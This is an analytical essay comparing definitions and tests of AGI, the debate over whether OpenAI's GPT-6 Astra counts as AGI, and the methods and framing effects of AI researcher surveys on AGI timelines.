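On this scale the chatbots of 2023 were emerging AGI, so Agüera y Arcas and his critics can both be right. Morris and colleagues thought that competent AGI, which nobody had built when they wrote, came closest to what most people had meant by the term. That bar is higher than "median" suggests, because "skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill. To be competent at translating Portuguese, for example, a system has to match the median person among the minority of people who can do it.

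OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues require only performance at or above the human level, so a machine that matched people would meet their definition but not OpenAI's. Neither definition specifies whether "most" refers to tasks, working hours or wages. These measures would give different answers, because a surgeon's hour costs far more than a cleaner's. Physical work counts in principle, but a system could qualify without doing any if desk work made up more than half the total.

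A product can also meet a definition based on money without being intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

The top-expert standard requires a system to match a leading tax lawyer, a leading chemist and a leading translator, though no one person is all three. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this standard. They want the abilities that one well-educated person often has, not a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. Their most demanding category is replacement AI, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. That is close to the full automation of labor in the Grace survey.

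### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues based their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The psychologists looked for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, so both tests probably measure the same broad ability. Most major intelligence tests now follow this classification.

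From it Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities and gave each a tenth of the total. They divided every ability into smaller ones with example tasks. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth two points each. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%, which signifies AGI. They reported two results:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
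|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The thirty-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a weak basis for predicting when a model will score 100%. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and the score for memory storage did not change. The gain took about two years, and the same pace would put a full score only a few years after GPT-5. In their October 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a full score unlikely within the next year.

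In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two results, although OpenAI and its competitors had released several stronger models by then. The scores therefore do not describe current AI. Some of the newer progress would not raise the scores anyway, because the test stops at the level of a proficient adult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics on this test, so GPT-6 Astra could not score higher.

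The adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is more accomplished than the wording suggests. The example questions ask about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Most graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, not just someone with a degree.

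They also admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Equal weights make speed count as much as reasoning, and the speed tests include reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and doing sums quickly, and nothing on the other seven speed tests. Someone who cares about scientific research might give speed two points and reasoning twenty, while someone who wants an AI receptionist might reverse those weights.

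Adding up points also lets strengths hide a fatal weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and compare it to a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead recalculates the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score drags down the rest. This goes too far the other way. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in culture. Its ordinary average is 80, and its geometric mean is 6.3. GPT-5 differed only in getting half marks for culture, and its geometric mean is 87.1. A few questions about current affairs and celebrities shouldn't make that much difference. (A true geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so even the 6.3 depends on the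 tiny number that stands in for it.)

### Does a notebook count as memory?

The zero for memory storage is the most important number in the table, because every employee has to remember new information. In the tests, a system must recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, or format a balance sheet to a standard that someone explained that week. Ordinary language models stop learning when their training ends. They can use whatever is in their context window, the text they can take in at one time, but a new conversation starts without it.

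Developers get round this by giving models very large context windows or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive and break down on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking facts up in a database can't replace memory. Astra has a newer workaround in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows.

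If Astra uses its notes to produce the right grocery list the next day, it has done the task, just as a person using a notebook would have. Refusing to count this would mean judging the system by its inner workings, which a performance-based definition was supposed to avoid. A fairer objection is that notes preserve facts much better than skill. A new bookkeeper who writes everything down is still slower and clumsier than one with six months' practice, and a tester could measure the same kind of difference in an AI without looking inside it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes a related gap in *A Definition of AGI*, which doesn't state whether a system passes if it can perform a task only when prompted.

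Memory is also a test case for the claim that AGI needs every ability. Henry Molaison, an American patient who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an IQ test. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence. But he couldn't live independently, which gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' view that lacking this ability is disqualifying.

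*A Definition of AGI* leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in one version of its underlying theory, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out. The theory doesn't require this omission. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensing and movement half the weight in its index of generality, so a system that reasoned flawlessly but had no body could score at most 50%.

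### One system, five verdicts

A hypothetical system is among the best in the world at mathematics and software. It writes, researches and analyses documents about as well as an ordinary professional. It can learn a new method within a session but forgets it afterwards, and it is very bad at physical work.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would readily call it AGI. Morris and colleagues would rate it a virtuoso at mathematics and at least emerging AGI overall. It probably qualifies as competent AGI if learning a new skill within a session is enough, but it fails if the skill has to last beyond that session.

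It fails the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Even with full marks for the other nine abilities, it would score only 90%, and further progress in mathematics would not raise that. Its physical clumsiness barely lowers its score.

Applying OpenAI's definition to the system requires some invented numbers. Suppose desk work makes up 60% of all paid work by value and physical work the other 40%. The system outperforms people at three quarters of the desk work, and the remaining quarter depends on knowledge that employees build up over months. Three quarters of 60% is 45%, so the system falls just short of "most" paid work. If the definition covered only desk work, the system would pass with 75%.

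It fails the top-expert standard because it performs only as well as an ordinary professional in most fields, and because learning on the job is itself a cognitive task. It would also fail any definition that requires it to do every task, including physical ones.

If engineers fix its memory next year but make no progress on robots, it could reach 100% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. It would also meet OpenAI's definition if it learned to do the remaining desk work better than people. If they instead build excellent robots but don't improve its memory, it could meet OpenAI's definition by doing three quarters of the physical work, while its score on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues would stay at 90% or lower. So AI could meet these definitions in different orders.

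### OpenAI's "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

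Brockman was vaguer about the moment in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said it might have come with the previous model, or might come with Astra or the next one, but somewhere in there "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people will call AGI as much as what a machine can do.

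Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* exaggerated the claim by reporting that OpenAI says Astra marks the arrival of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition. But Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, correctly separated Brockman's opinion from the position of the company, which wasn't officially calling Astra AGI.

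OpenAI's own figures are mixed. Besides its mathematics score, Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, though its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored just 18.1%. The AutomationBench score doesn't measure how much of the economy's work Astra can do, but it gives little support to the claim that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

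In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester says that AGI has arrived because Astra meets the definition Forrester published thirteen months earlier for the first of four stages. At this stage, AI is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Many people would call that a useful specialist tool, and it is almost the opposite of the "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's definition.

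A more ambitious version of the claim is that current systems already match a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* checks this against the 2025 scores and finds that it fails, because the standard requires parity across all ten abilities and the systems are very uneven. Defenders of the claim can answer that the scores are old and that no human expert is good at everything. Checking the first objection requires new scores, which anyone could produce, since Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tasks for people to grade by hand. The second objection is an argument for a different definition. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra came out, Todd also concluded that AI did not meet the most prominent definitions, since it was superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost everyone at others.

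Bach and Goertzel also think that something is missing. Bach complains about how much text models have to read, as part of a broader demand for a system that is much more compact than a person and learns and reasons much better. That is more than AGI usually means, because people don't meet his standard either. Training still falls well short of it, but performance within a new task has improved. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reports in OpenAI's announcement that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

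Goertzel says Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. That alone is an objection to calling Astra superintelligent, since a system can match people without surpassing them. His complaint that it lacks a creative spark bears more directly on AGI. That complaint is hardest to defend in mathematics, where Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. But Goertzel may be thinking of the ability to decide which problems are worth working on, which is quite different from helping mathematicians with an existing one.

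### Who is moving the bar?

Enthusiasts have long complained that whenever AI does something clever, people decide that it didn't require intelligence. Musser agrees that this used to happen. After programs beat people at chess and Go, and again when chatbots appeared, the field redefined intelligence to exclude machines. Forrester accuses the industry of stretching the definition of AGI for years, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the term "a constantly moving goalpost".

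Some of this movement happened because a test turned out to be bad. People once expected that a machine able to beat a chess champion could do much else. Deep Blue beat the champion and could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general ability. Dropping the test was sensible and didn't change what researchers wanted to build. Gubrud's 1997 definition is still demanding.

The complaint is stronger when people praise a test until a machine passes it. ARC-AGI-3 has AGI in its name, and Kamradt says that Astra has effectively reached human level on it. Yet Ganglani (2026) reports in *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* that ARC Prize won't call Astra AGI. The refusal is defensible, because one ability doesn't make a system general. But anyone who names a test after AGI should say beforehand what a perfect score would prove.

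Critics of the companies make the opposite charge. Musser writes that the leading laboratories now want to erase the distinction between machine and human that the field once defended. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit either the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) thinks the term has become marketing and largely blames OpenAI.

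OpenAI's changing language gives this charge some support. Its 2018 charter set a demanding condition about economically valuable work. An earlier agreement with Microsoft also attached contractual consequences to AGI, which gave the definition legal importance, but those consequences had gone by September 2026. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler quotes from The New Stack. That description includes no test that a system could fail. The charter's condition is easier to check, but Brockman did not measure Astra against it in his answer.

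## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed published researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, about when AI will reach human level. In the latest round, 1,580 people who had published at top AI venues replied, and AI Impacts subtitled the results "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Many of the dates people cite still come from the 2023 round, including the much-quoted 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. Sarma and colleagues also relied on that round in their April 2026 review.

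That date marked a sudden change of opinion. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' answers had hardly moved.

### Before ChatGPT

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. They were asked when a machine would be able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was a 50% chance by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

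Attendees of AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and they probably took AGI more seriously in 2012 than most of the field did. Their median forecast was 2040. The median among the most-cited authors was 2050, but only 29 of them answered, which is too few to represent the whole field. The ten-year gap is modest for groups with such different reasons to care about AGI.

Müller and Bostrom's milestone was also easy by later standards, since the machine had to match a typical worker in most professions, at any price. AI Impacts set a much higher bar for its high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A forecast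 of 2047 for this milestone is therefore a stronger claim than the same forecast for Müller and Bostrom's. Sarma and colleagues blur the difference by using the older wording to describe HLMI in the Grace survey.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The first three rounds produced these 50% dates:

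| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The FAOL dates are many decades later than the HLMI dates, even though the two milestones are nearly the same, so the two columns are best read together.

A separate team got much the same result between the first two rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to 2,652 researchers in late 2019, of whom 524 responded. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all tasks that people can do. Researchers' 50% date therefore stayed at about 2060 for six years, while language models developed from a minor research topic into systems that could write passable essays.

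### From 2060 to 2047

Grace and colleagues ran one survey in the summer of 2022 and the next in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. In the second survey, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving was thirteen years earlier than in the first, and the date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. The 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was forty-eight years earlier.

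Researchers had changed their minds, or at least their survey answers, and new respondents don't explain the shift. In 2022 Grace and colleagues invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 they added four more venues. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole group. The questions were also almost identical in both years.

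The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average their 50% dates moved just one year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of the tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI, which moved thirteen years earlier. If a task is eight years off and its date moves a year earlier in the fourteen months between rounds, the wait shrinks by about a quarter. The wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, from 37 years to 24.

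The comparison with 2016 is harder to explain. Respondents in later rounds gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, yet by 2023 they expected HLMI fourteen years sooner. If people estimated the HLMI date by adding up the steps toward it, slower steps should have made it later. Many respondents probably estimate it in some other way, perhaps from a general sense of how fast the field is moving.

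Grace and colleagues also used an indirect method. They asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. If a researcher said their area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the projection would be another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 from the direct question about HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

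This gives the earlier date some support, because people know more about the past of their own field than about the future of all fields. The projected date could still be too late, because it leaves out acceleration. 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% thought it had been slower. The date could also be too early, because machines can't do *every* task until they can do those in the slowest area, which a median doesn't measure.

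### The disagreement behind one date

Grace and colleagues get a single date from more than a thousand people by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. Adamczewski points out that both steps require judgement. Averaging can also produce a date that hardly anyone believes, or one that changes a lot when a few people change their minds.

Suppose that four of ten respondents are sure HLMI will come around 2035, and the other six are sure it will come around 2080. The average curve climbs to 40% around 2035, stays flat for decades and doesn't cross 50% until around 2080. If two of the six switch to 2035, the curve reaches 60% around that year, and the group's 50% date becomes 45 years earlier even though only two people changed their minds.

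Real answers are less clustered than in this example, so group dates jump less. But individual researchers disagree enormously about when HLMI will arrive. Some of the curves that Grace and colleagues plotted approach 100% within a couple of decades, while others are still near zero. The 2047 date summarizes the group's average curve fairly well but is a poor guide to what any particular researcher expects. It is also a different kind of average from the one Müller and Bostrom reported, which was the median of people's answers.

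Grace and colleagues warn that the error band around the average curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people had answered. The narrower band doesn't show that researchers were converging, since a large enough sample gives a precise average even when respondents disagree widely.

In all three earlier rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2016, the first group expected it in 30 years and the second in 74. Both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so it is hard to see how better information could explain such a large difference. Attitudes to technology, or habits in answering surveys, may account for much of it. Forecasts differed little between researchers who had published at different venues among the six surveyed.

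### Who gets asked

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six leading venues, around 20,000 people, and offered them $50 each. Choosing experts by where they have published, rather than by reputation, is a clear rule that another team could apply, and it stops the organisers from picking people whose views they already know.

Publishing at a leading venue shows that someone can do AI research, but selecting people this way misses those in company laboratories who no longer publish and whose views may well differ. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 expected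 companies or governments to keep more and more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, researchers outside those companies will increasingly have to base their forecasts on older models.

Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how large the divide is, but its subject could change a timeline by decades. In both 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues presented survey respondents with the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that HLMI already existed, but a weaker form of this feedback could begin earlier, as soon as AI does a large share of AI research.

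### Who answers

AI Impacts got responses from 17% of the people it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates are low but ordinary for this kind of work. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and about 10% was normal for lists of more than 20,000 people.

A low response rate biases the results only if people who reply think differently from those who don't. This might happen if people who are very interested in the future of AI are more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions.

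AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends the method, estimates that around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. One who did so in 2023 was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who thought many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, but twelve explanations from tens of thousands of people are far too few to estimate how common any reason was.

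Comparing the people who answered with those who didn't gives better evidence. In 2023, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many non-respondents and found that people with a first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Since that group expects HLMI sooner, a representative sample would probably have given a date earlier than 2047. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

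Most of AI Impacts' other checks concern the survey's questions about human extinction, which have attracted the fiercest criticism. In one, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. This is good evidence that the extinction figures are not due to worried respondents. It is only indirect evidence about the forecast dates, because someone can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it.

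### Expertise and guesswork

Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. But it also means that the rest were forecasting something they had not thought about in much depth. They knew a great deal about AI but had perhaps a few minutes to estimate probabilities for the 2040s.

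Averaging forecasts helps when people's mistakes are independent, because guesses that are too early cancel guesses that are too late, but it doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares. If most researchers in 2022 underrated what larger language models would be able to do, surveying ten times as many of them would have given a more precise average with the same error. The drop of thirteen years after ChatGPT suggests that they did share such a mistake, or that they overreacted together in 2023.

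Events since then favour the first explanation, technical knowledge. When Todd scored recent predictions in October 2026, AI experts had done better than superforecasters but had still underestimated the pace of progress. However, accuracy over eighteen months may be a poor guide to accuracy over twenty-four years.

Grace also makes a more basic defence of the surveys. Governments already rely on some view of a technology's future when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it, and she would rather they used the open guesses of well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be involved in the decision. She doesn't ask anyone to treat the exact numbers as reliable. This is a sensible case for running the surveys, and also a reason to be suspicious when somebody quotes "2047" without a range.

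### A survey that doesn't ask for dates

Some social scientists think asking researchers for dates is a mistake. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes. They argue that forecasting surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science.

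That complaint is fair about headlines but less fair about the surveys themselves, since a respondent who gives three probabilities expresses uncertainty much more fully than one who ticks "agree". The closest O'Donovan and colleagues came to asking about timing was a statement that AGI is inevitable. Of their respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

These answers are nearly useless for estimating when AGI will arrive. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, so respondents could have had different milestones in mind. "Inevitable" also doesn't specify a date, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2150 can agree with the statement, while one who expects it in 2030 unless governments step in can disagree. The result does show that a quarter of the researchers surveyed reject the idea that AGI is inevitable, which is easy to forget when reading surveys that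 ask only when it will arrive.

O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from a wider pool than AI Impacts did. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The pool included scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Respondents were unpaid, and more than three quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations.

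The two teams disagree about how many people replied. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives the same survey 4% and contrasts that with its own 15%. Both figures for the attitude survey are correct, but they count different things:

| Share of those invited | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
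| Counted in the results | 15% | 4.3% |

The last two figures for O'Donovan and colleagues are calculated from their totals of 5,318 completed surveys and 4,260 surveys analyzed. The analysis left out people who had not ticked a consent box. AI Impacts did about two to three times better on each of these measures, probably in part because it paid participants. It also did more to check for bias. AI Impacts also complained that O'Donovan and colleagues were unclear about how they chose their population, but this complaint is weaker now that O'Donovan and colleagues have described the procedure in their 2026 paper.

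O'Donovan and colleagues prefer a smaller survey of 475 members of the AAAI, which asked researchers to reflect on their own field. In it, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is an opinion about a method, though people often quote it as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher could think one more idea is needed and expect somebody to have it next year. It is also unclear how much a training method can change before it stops being a "current approach".

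### Old answers to a fast-moving question

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released a preprint of the 2023 survey within three months, but the journal version came out two years after the researchers answered. The results of the newest round took longer to appear. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for surveys more recent than the 2023 one, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and later that year AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". Zhang and colleagues published their 2019 survey in 2022. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in the summer of 2024 and published them in March 2026.

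Respondents to the 2023 survey gave their answers more than three years ago, when GPT-4 was the best model they could use. The 50% date had moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months before that, so 2047 may no longer reflect what AI researchers think.

More recent studies of researchers have focused on questions other than timelines. The 2025 interviews were mainly about automated AI research. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That may reflect shorter timelines, but a researcher who expects AGI in 2060 could also want a slowdown, because they think preparing for it will take that long.

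Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which is now close. If that year passes without HLMI, that alone will not make their forecast wrong, because events with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

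## Experiments with the wording of the question

The widely quoted 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) combines answers to two versions of the same question. Half the respondents estimated probabilities for given years (the fixed-years question), and the other half estimated years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities question).

Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions of the question at random, which makes this part of the survey an experiment. Each half of the respondents should contain about the same mix of optimists and sceptics, so any clear difference between their answers is due to the wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

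Grace and colleagues kept each respondent on one format for the whole survey to avoid confusion, so the experiment can't show how any one person would have reconciled the two. According to AI Impacts, test respondents took the survey beforehand while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. That makes it less likely that misunderstanding explains the results.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

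In 2023, people asked the fixed-probabilities question put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, around 2040, while those asked the fixed-years question put it 34 years away, around 2057. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Both figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers, but the raw answers show the same thing. Adamczewski reports that the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question were 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. Drawing straight lines between those points gives a rough comparison with the median answers to the fixed-years question:

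| Years after the survey | Chance of HLMI, from people who named dates | Chance of HLMI, from people who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

The effect also appeared in forecasts of when machines would be able to do a single job, that of a retail salesperson. Respondents asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median of 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% chose 2043 or earlier. The median probability for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of those asked for the year when it would reach 90% chose a year before 2073.

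One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Someone with only a vague sense that HLMI is "maybe fifteen years off" reads the numbers ten, twenty and forty. Seeing forty makes a forty-year wait seem reasonable to consider, and writing 95% beside it may feel rash, so the person spreads the probability across the whole range. The fixed-probabilities question lists no years, so respondents have to supply their own.

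A second possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities question gives respondents no way to answer "never", a problem that may also have affected the forecasts of conscious AI. This probably explains only part of the difference. A typical respondent would have to give HLMI about a one-in-three chance of never arriving to turn the 77% in the table into 50%, and more than a one-in-two chance to turn 23% into 10%. For comparison, the median researcher in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues gave a 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience.

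A survey team could test the anchoring explanation by offering some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 40 and 80. If anchoring is the main cause, people who see the longer periods should give later dates.

The format doesn't always shift answers in the same direction. Dreksler and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability of conscious AI by certain years and others for dates. The first group gave a slightly higher chance by 2034 than the second group's dates imply, but a much lower chance by 2100.

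### All tasks or all jobs

The second experiment produced a much larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about all tasks (HLMI) and another 774 about all occupations (the full automation of labor, or FAOL). Respondents put the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2047 and the chance of FAOL at 50% by 2116.

The researchers' answers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, but the two dates should be close together, with FAOL no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching, deciding when not to operate, and fitting all of these together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and everyone else's. FAOL could even arrive somewhat earlier than HLMI, because "every task" includes things that nobody does for a living.

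The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, and it appears in both question formats. People who named dates gave a median wait of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for the same chance of FAOL. People who named probabilities gave a median chance of 30% for HLMI within twenty years and 2% for FAOL.

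AI Impacts assigned the two questions to different people at random, and with groups this large, chance would not produce such a gap three times in a row. Differences between the groups therefore don't explain it. Asking the questions separately does help explain why the contradiction persisted, because a person who had to answer both on one page would probably have noticed that the answers should match and changed one of them.

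A better explanation is the order of the questions. Before the main question, the FAOL respondents forecast when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace judges until 2100 can hardly then answer that they will replace all workers by 2050.

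This did not necessarily make the FAOL answers less accurate. "All occupations" includes the one hardest to automate, so a careful forecaster should think about it, and people asked about "every task" may have pictured a typical task instead. On the other hand, the jobs that come to mind as the last to be automated may be those in which people prefer a human being, such as priest or professional footballer. The instructions told respondents to ignore such advantages, but a respondent who has just named one of these jobs may find that difficult.

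The HLMI respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL respondents did not, so they could allow for a world war or an economic collapse, which should make their dates later.

But disruption can't account for most of the gap. Among people who gave probabilities, the *mean* chance within twenty years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. For disruption alone to reduce 35% to 12%, respondents would have to think, on average, that there was about a 65% chance of a catastrophe stopping AI research before it reached the goal. Some may be that pessimistic, but the average AI researcher probably isn't.

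The words may also matter, since "task" suggests something small and well defined, such as folding laundry, while "occupation" suggests years of training, difficult clients and responsibility for mistakes. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they say respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

"Full automation of labor" also sounds like a change in the economy, in which machines have actually replaced all workers. Sarma and colleagues, policy analysts at RAND, misread it that way in a report about forecasting, although the definition includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so some respondents with only a few minutes to answer probably made the same mistake. Their dates would then include the decades they expected employers, unions and regulators to delay adoption.

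If FAOL included deployment, as Sarma and colleagues mistakenly say, the 69-year gap would be a forecast of how slowly the economy will adopt a finished technology, and economists who expect slow adoption could cite it. Because the question doesn't include deployment, the gap is mostly a sign that researchers' answers depend on the wording.

This experiment can't separate the explanations, because Grace and colleagues changed the noun, the preceding questions and the assumption about disruption all at once. The format experiment changed little except which numbers respondents saw and which they had to supply. A cleaner version of this one would ask some people the FAOL question without first asking about the four jobs, and ask others the FAOL question with the assumption about disruption added.

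The survey's third estimate, the 19-year projection based on respondents' reports of progress in their own areas, is much closer to the HLMI date. But it describes a typical area of AI and provides little information about the occupation hardest to automate, which the FAOL respondents had just been thinking about.

### Which date people repeat

Writers who cite these forecasts usually give only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

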